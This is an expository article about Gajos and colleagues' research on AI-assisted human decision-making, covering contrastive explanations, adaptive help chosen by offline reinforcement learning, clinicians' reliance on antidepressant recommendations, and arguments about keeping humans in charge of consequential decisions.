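The simulated AI in these experiments was always right. This strengthens the negative results, because people failed to learn even from perfect advice, but the experiments don't show what happens when someone has only a misleading explanation. Participants were also tested within minutes, and arrows on the explanation-only screen pointed to the explanation, which may have drawn extra attention to it.

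It is hard to persuade busy professionals to use an AI that withholds its answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. Most systems list all the reasons for their choice. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the AI chose one option over another that the person was likely to choose. For example, if someone wants to become more flexible and most people would suggest running, the useful explanation is that running does little for flexibility.

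The system builds such an explanation in four steps:

1. A task model chooses the AI's recommendation.
2. A second model predicts what an average person would choose.
3. The system compares the two options and keeps only the relevant differences.
4. A language model puts those differences into words and adds the common-sense knowledge needed to understand them.

The prediction lets the system address a likely mistake without first asking for the person's answer. In an online experiment with 628 people who recommended exercises for fictional clients, contrastive explanations improved unaided decisions significantly more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy while the AI was helping. Asking people for their own answer first led to similar accuracy and learning but made them feel less competent and less in control.

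The Intelligent Interactive Systems Group at Harvard presents contrasting the system's choice with a plausible alternative as essential to the learning, but the evidence for that part is weaker. People learned more when the system contrasted its choice with a predicted answer than with a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. The result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the 2022 study, in which people learned nothing from explanations of the difference between two meals when a recommendation came with them. The 2025 experiment measured only short-term learning, so it cannot show whether people would keep the skill after months of using such a system.

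Evidence on everyday use of language models is mixed. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes a study in which chatbots helped people spot misinformation at the time, but regular use did not necessarily teach them this skill and may have weakened it. In a review, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point to considerable evidence that people remember less when they can store information externally, such as on a computer.

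Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction*. They analyzed 128,569 conversations and found that some users engage with a model in ways that leave room for learning. Unlike Gajos and Mamykina, however, they did not measure what people could do once the help was gone.

### Adapting the help to the person

If forcing annoys some people, and some learn more than others from explanations alone, a system could choose the kind of help that suits the person and the case. This brought Gajos back to the idea behind SUPPLE, except that the system now had to choose how to give advice instead of which sliders and menus to show.

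Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, first needed a quick way to tell who overrelies on AI. Their participants played doctors who had 20 minutes to treat as many sick aliens as possible by solving a logic puzzle for each one. The researchers occasionally planted a "probe," a question with deliberately wrong advice. In a study of 147 people, they could tell from a person's answers to two probes, with 92 percent accuracy, whether that person was in the more overreliant half. Adding personality scores and response times did not improve the accuracy.

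In the second study, with 526 people, the system used two probes to decide when to show each person advice. It showed overreliant people advice only when the AI was certain. It showed the others advice whether or not the AI was certain, since they could check a wrong suggestion and use it to reach the right answer.

With this policy, the overreliant group scored 3 percentage points above the AI's own accuracy, compared with 3 points below it when advice always came first and 10 points below it when the type of help varied at random. Across all participants, however, personalization brought no significant improvement. It also slowed the less overreliant group to 51 seconds per question, compared with 44 when advice always came first. A later analysis suggested that these people had not had enough time with the varied help to form a habit of checking the AI, so adapting help to people's behavior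 can also change that behavior.

A more general method uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues described it in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and a journal version followed in 2026. "Offline" means that the software learns from past records instead of experimenting on people while they make real decisions.

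The researchers collected the records from 142 people who chose exercises for fictional clients. On 24 questions each, these people received one of four kinds of help, assigned largely at random: nothing, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. The software described each situation by five facts:

- whether the person was high or low in Need for Cognition;
- which of four concepts the question tested, such as safety or the client's goal;
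- whether the AI was right;
- how well the person had done on that concept so far;
- how much the person knew at the start.

That makes 64 situations, and with four kinds of help the software has a table of 256 values to learn. It goes through the records repeatedly and adjusts each value Q by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the help given and r is the reward. The next situation is s′, and the maximum is over the kinds of help a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment, and γ sets how much later rewards count. To maximize accuracy, the researchers rewarded correct answers and set γ to 0, so each value approaches the average accuracy with that help in that situation. To maximize learning, they rewarded correct answers on later questions without AI and set γ to 0.99. The system looks up the current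 situation and gives the help with the highest value. The 142 people made about 3,400 decisions, or only about 13 for each value in the table.

In two further online experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policies trained for accuracy beat every other kind of support. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a later manuscript of the paper, also reports cases where person and AI together did better than either alone, which earlier designs had rarely achieved. Learning was harder to improve. The policy trained for it beat the accuracy policy only in the smaller experiment, and only among people low in Need for Cognition. The researchers attributed this to the software having too few proven teaching methods to choose from. People low in Need for Cognition also seldom asked for optional help, so a help button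 may do little for them.

The researchers had planted the AI's errors, and they gave both adaptive systems the locations of those errors as if this were the AI's own uncertainty. The systems could therefore withhold advice when it was wrong. Real models sometimes assign high confidence to wrong answers, so the gains in accuracy would probably be smaller outside the laboratory. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic.

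In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapted the help to the user's current trust in the AI. They report that this improved decision accuracy by up to 20 percent. They also reduced overreliance by selectively inserting forced pauses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had proposed a similar approach in 2021 to keep the benefit of forcing without imposing it on every decision.

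## The antidepressant tool and Gajos's case for supporting the person who decides

In the experiments with meals and exercises, Gajos and his colleagues assumed that a more accurate decision was worth having. A medical project with Doshi-Velez made him less sure. After several years, the two concluded that they had been working on the wrong problem.

Doctors choose antidepressants largely by trial and error, and according to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2026 review, only about 42 to 53 percent of patients respond. Doshi-Velez had built a machine learning system that suggested drugs for people who had already tried a couple of antidepressants without success. The team then had to work out how to introduce it into doctors' practices and what explanations to show.

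### How clinicians used the advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested how clinicians respond to such suggestions. They recruited 220 people who prescribe antidepressants in the United States, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each participant chose a drug in 17 scenarios built from five fictional patients. For each patient, one drug had already failed and one medical condition made some of the others a poor choice.

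Five scenarios came without advice. In the other twelve, the screen listed five drugs, with the recommended one at the top, and showed the predicted chance that the patient would stay on each for at least three months. The researchers simulated this advice instead of running a real model so that they could control the errors. They made a third of the recommendations wrong, such as venlafaxine for a patient with a history of hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines favor other drugs.

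The advice came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation at all;
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes;
- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the prediction;
- prescribing rules of thumb, such as favoring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

Five senior specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice, and participants received the score of the drug they picked.

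| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinician with correct advice | 0.384 |
| Clinician with wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Clinician with wrong advice and patient features | 0.262 |
| Clinician with advice, all cases | 0.356 |
| Simulated AI alone | 0.667 |

Correct advice made no significant difference to clinicians' choices, but wrong advice made them significantly worse. Of the kinds of explanation, only the list of patient features, when paired with wrong advice, lowered scores significantly below the unaided level. Clinicians were about equally confident in every condition, so they apparently did not notice that their choices had changed.

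Jacobs and colleagues emphasized the danger of overreliance, but the clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. If they had accepted every recommendation, right or wrong, they would have scored 0.667. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity, and clinicians with more familiarity tended to score slightly lower. The design probably encouraged some of this distrust, because the researchers labeled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants could not learn how far to trust any of them. The experiment also measured agreement with five experts about imaginary patients, so it has no data on how real patients would respond to the drugs.

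### What the doctors needed instead

The team kept working with doctors, who came to see that the tool was drawing their attention away from the patient. Gajos said in *How to reject mediocrity*, an interview for the *Harvard Gazette*, that the doctors "needed a more invested patient" rather than a slightly more effective drug (Boles, 2026). Doctors made a difference by talking with patients, making sure they understood the options and were committed to the treatment. Gajos concluded that software should help doctor and patient have that conversation.

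Suppose two drugs have nearly the same predicted chance of success, but one causes weight gain more often and the other disturbs sleep more often. A recommender would name the drug with the slightly higher predicted chance of success. A tool designed to support the conversation between doctor and patient would show them both drugs and their side effects. A patient who already sleeps badly could then choose the first drug, knowing that it may cause weight gain.

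The advice in the 2021 experiment already included a prediction, based on the patient's records, of whether the patient would stay on the drug. But the doctors thought they could change whether patients stayed on it by talking to them. Their view is plausible and comes from clinical experience, but confirming it would require a trial comparing how long patients stay on their drugs, and how well they recover, with each kind of tool.

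### The argument of the 2024 essay

Before the interview, Gajos had turned the case into general advice. *Keep calm and carry on, with or without AI* (Gajos, Pan and Lin, 2024) addresses professionals who believe their organization urgently needs AI. Weiwei Pan, like Gajos and Lin, works at Harvard's engineering school.

They argue that a profession should first identify the tasks in which a mistake can seriously affect somebody and work out what makes them hard. It should then insist that AI help with that difficulty while a person makes the decision and answers for it. Their example is a humanitarian negotiator planning how to approach a hostile counterpart. If the negotiator has too many notes and transcripts to go through, AI can summarize them. If the negotiator tends to settle on the first idea, AI can offer a range of others. If the aims conflict, for example because delivering aid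 faster would put aid workers at greater risk, AI can help apply the same criteria to each option.

Gajos and colleagues regard a system that recommends an option and justifies it as automation, because it tells the person what to do instead of helping them reach their own decision. They say that such systems lead to worse decisions than people expect, hinder learning on the job, and take away professionals' authority while leaving them accountable. The group's experiments on overreliance and learning support the first two complaints but did not examine the third, which concerns how organizations assign blame. The criticism is also too strong if it covers every recommendation, since Gajos's own contrastive explanations, published a few months after the essay, came with a recommendation and still improved people's skills. Gajos and colleagues do leave room for well-designed explanations, and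 they mainly object to using the same format everywhere.

Professionals should also say what counts as success in their work. Otherwise administrators and technologists will assume it means lower cost and greater efficiency, and automation will follow. In health care, the measures might include how actively patients take part in their treatment, the quality of their relationship with the doctor, and burnout among staff. This takes some effort. In the antidepressant project, both the doctors and the AI researchers at first assumed the solution was a recommendation to the doctor. Gajos and colleagues think the project lacked a third kind of expert, a designer who could work out where to intervene and foresee the side effects of doing so.

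The rest of the essay argues against rushing to adopt AI. It borrows the term "charismatic technology" from Morgan Ames, a professor who uses it for technologies with the power to distort public debate. The essay lists three such distortions for AI: people exaggerate what it can do, how urgently an organization must adopt it, and how inevitable adoption is. Gajos and colleagues expect an unsuitable system to do more harm than a delay would, because such a system is hard to remove. They advise professions to pause discussions of technology if they don't yet understand their own problem, and they count it as a success if the best solution turns out not to involve AI.

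In the *Gazette* interview, Gajos also argued that small improvements in professionals' work often fail to benefit society. People assume, he said, that if doctors prescribe 5 percent more accurately, the population will be healthier, or that if teachers save 5 percent of their time, children will be smarter. He considered the connection very indirect and said designers should aim at the social result itself. The antidepressant tool is an awkward example of this because it never made the doctors more accurate, so it cannot show how much greater accuracy would have helped patients.

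### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

The essay's claim about capability has held up less well than its other claims. In December 2024, Gajos and colleagues wrote that AI's verified capabilities in real-life applications were still limited. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI system MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

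Simulated cases are not real-life applications, so they do not strictly refute the sentence in the essay, but it is no longer a good guide to what AI can do in diagnosis. The advice not to hurry is also weaker. Waiting does little harm when a tool is about as good as the doctor, but if the tool can correctly diagnose more than twice as many hard cases, the delay will harm some patients. The argument about 5 percent gains does not apply to differences of 33 and 47 percentage points.

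Leaving the decision to a person also becomes harder to defend. A physician who overrules a more accurate system will sometimes give a patient the wrong diagnosis. In the antidepressant study, the simulated AI scored higher alone (0.667) than clinicians did with its advice (0.356). Someone who cared only about matching the experts' choice would let the AI choose. To argue against that, Gajos has to rely on other considerations, such as who answers for a mistake and whether doctors keep the skill to notice one. The Microsoft figures compare the AI with physicians, so they do not show how well the two would do together. An AI assistant can raise or lower a team's accuracy, and *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes an attempt to identify when it will do each.

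The argument about measures of success is much stronger. The best antidepressant for a patient depends partly on what the patient wants, whereas the diagnosis does not. An AI could diagnose depression correctly every time, and people might still be unwilling to take the drug. This is a reason to judge medical AI by more than its accuracy, but not to keep it out of diagnosis. Gajos also regards human relationships as part of healing, which would give the doctor a role even if an AI diagnosed perfectly. Accuracy scores don't measure how large that role is, so it remains an empirical question.

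### Advice in medical emergencies

Another study Gajos co-wrote complicates the essay's case against recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the treatment of badly injured children, where a team may have only minutes to decide on a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US health systems judged 12 cases that were based on real patients and chosen to be close calls. Participants heard a recording of about 90 seconds describing each case and had another 30 seconds to finish judging it.

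Participants had no AI support for some cases. For others, a simulated AI display summarized the patient's condition as the recording played and highlighted abnormal findings. For a third set of cases, the same display added recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

With the summary and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no support. The summary alone did not significantly improve accuracy. But the difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the result does not prove that recommendations work better than information alone. Neither display slowed people down, and the researchers found no sign that accuracy depended on whether the recommendation was right.

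It is also unclear how much the recommendations contributed. In about a third of decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the advice appeared. Correct advice was on screen for 203 decisions, and participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of them. Final answers chosen while the recording was still playing were right 64 percent of the time in the version with recommendations and 55 percent with the summary alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. People dropping wrong answers once they saw the advice may explain some of that gap, but 15 corrections probably cannot explain all of it.

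Mastrianni and colleagues think the recommendations often worked like a cognitive forcing function, because they arrived after most people had formed a view and made some reconsider. This is quite different from the automation the essay describes. Yet the participants shared the concern about authority that the essay raises. Twelve ignored the recommendations, and several feared legal trouble or their team's distrust if they went against the system. A surgical resident expected to be more afraid to contradict the AI during a real emergency, despite having no idea how accurate it was.

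### Negotiators, people who contest decisions, and funders

The essay's negotiation example came from fieldwork. Humanitarian negotiators try to reach people in conflict zones, often by bargaining unarmed with armed groups. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) worked with 32 of these negotiators for *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*. They interviewed 14 about their work, then had 15 experienced negotiators compare ChatGPT with a prototype that helped them analyze a situation and explore possible compromises and the risks of each.

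The negotiators preferred this kind of help to being told which strategy to use. They found ChatGPT hard to use because they could not easily break their work into prompts, a step the prototype handled for them. To the researchers' surprise, the negotiators tolerated occasional invented facts and biases, because they already check information with their peers. That protection depends on experience, so a novice might be less safe. The negotiators did not expect language models to become essential to their work, and they worried about confidentiality. These findings are evidence about what experts want from a tool, but Ma and colleagues did not measure whether anyone negotiated better access to people in need.

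A negotiator makes the decision, but other people, such as a tenant whom a screening program turns down, only live with the result. The Intelligent Interactive Systems Group at Harvard lists among its current projects decision tools that support contestation and serve the welfare of the people a decision affects. At the 2026 CHI conference, according to CHARM's publication list, Upadhyay, Gajos and three colleagues presented a study of the barriers people face in gathering information to contest an AI decision, and of their workarounds. Meaningful accountability to the tenant requires that someone be able to find out what went wrong, and leaving a person in charge of the decision does not guarantee that.

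Funders can decide a project's purpose before any designer joins it. In *Come to us first* (2024), Hongjin Lin and colleagues studied "AI for social good" from the perspective of community organizations, whose staff described how funders' priorities shaped a project's goals, solutions and definition of success. In *Funding AI for Good* (2025), Lin, Kawakami and colleagues then turned to the funders, examining 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 companies, foundations, nonprofits and government agencies.

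Several documents presented AI as certain to do good and as a solution to vast problems, such as public health, with little about the particular place or people. Many measured success by technical products, and only some by benefits to the community. Most encouraged collaboration across disciplines, but with few exceptions they expected communities only to give feedback, often late in the project, rather than help decide what the project should be. Lin and colleagues recommend that funders pay for building relationships and for maintenance after launch, and involve communities in writing the calls. They analyzed the language of the documents, not the results of the projects, so they cannot say how much a better call would improve the resulting projects.

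### CHARM

Gajos now pursues these ideas through the Center for Human-Driven AI Research and Methods (CHARM), which he co-founded at Harvard's engineering school. He leads it with Doshi-Velez, Glassman and Hanspeter Pfister, a visualization researcher. The *Gazette* described it in November 2026 as a new initiative. Doshi-Velez's research group also works on AI accountability and regulation, but the 2024 essay gives advice on adoption and does not cover regulation or catastrophic risk from AI.

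CHARM's members want to judge a tool by whether it leaves people stronger as well as by whether it completes the task. If a summary saves a negotiator an hour, for example, they also want to know whether it prepared the negotiator for the next meeting. Glassman told Boles that products can feel magical when they speed people up, even if they erode knowledge and skill over time. To find out whether a tool has this effect, researchers have to follow its users for months, which takes much longer than scoring its answers.
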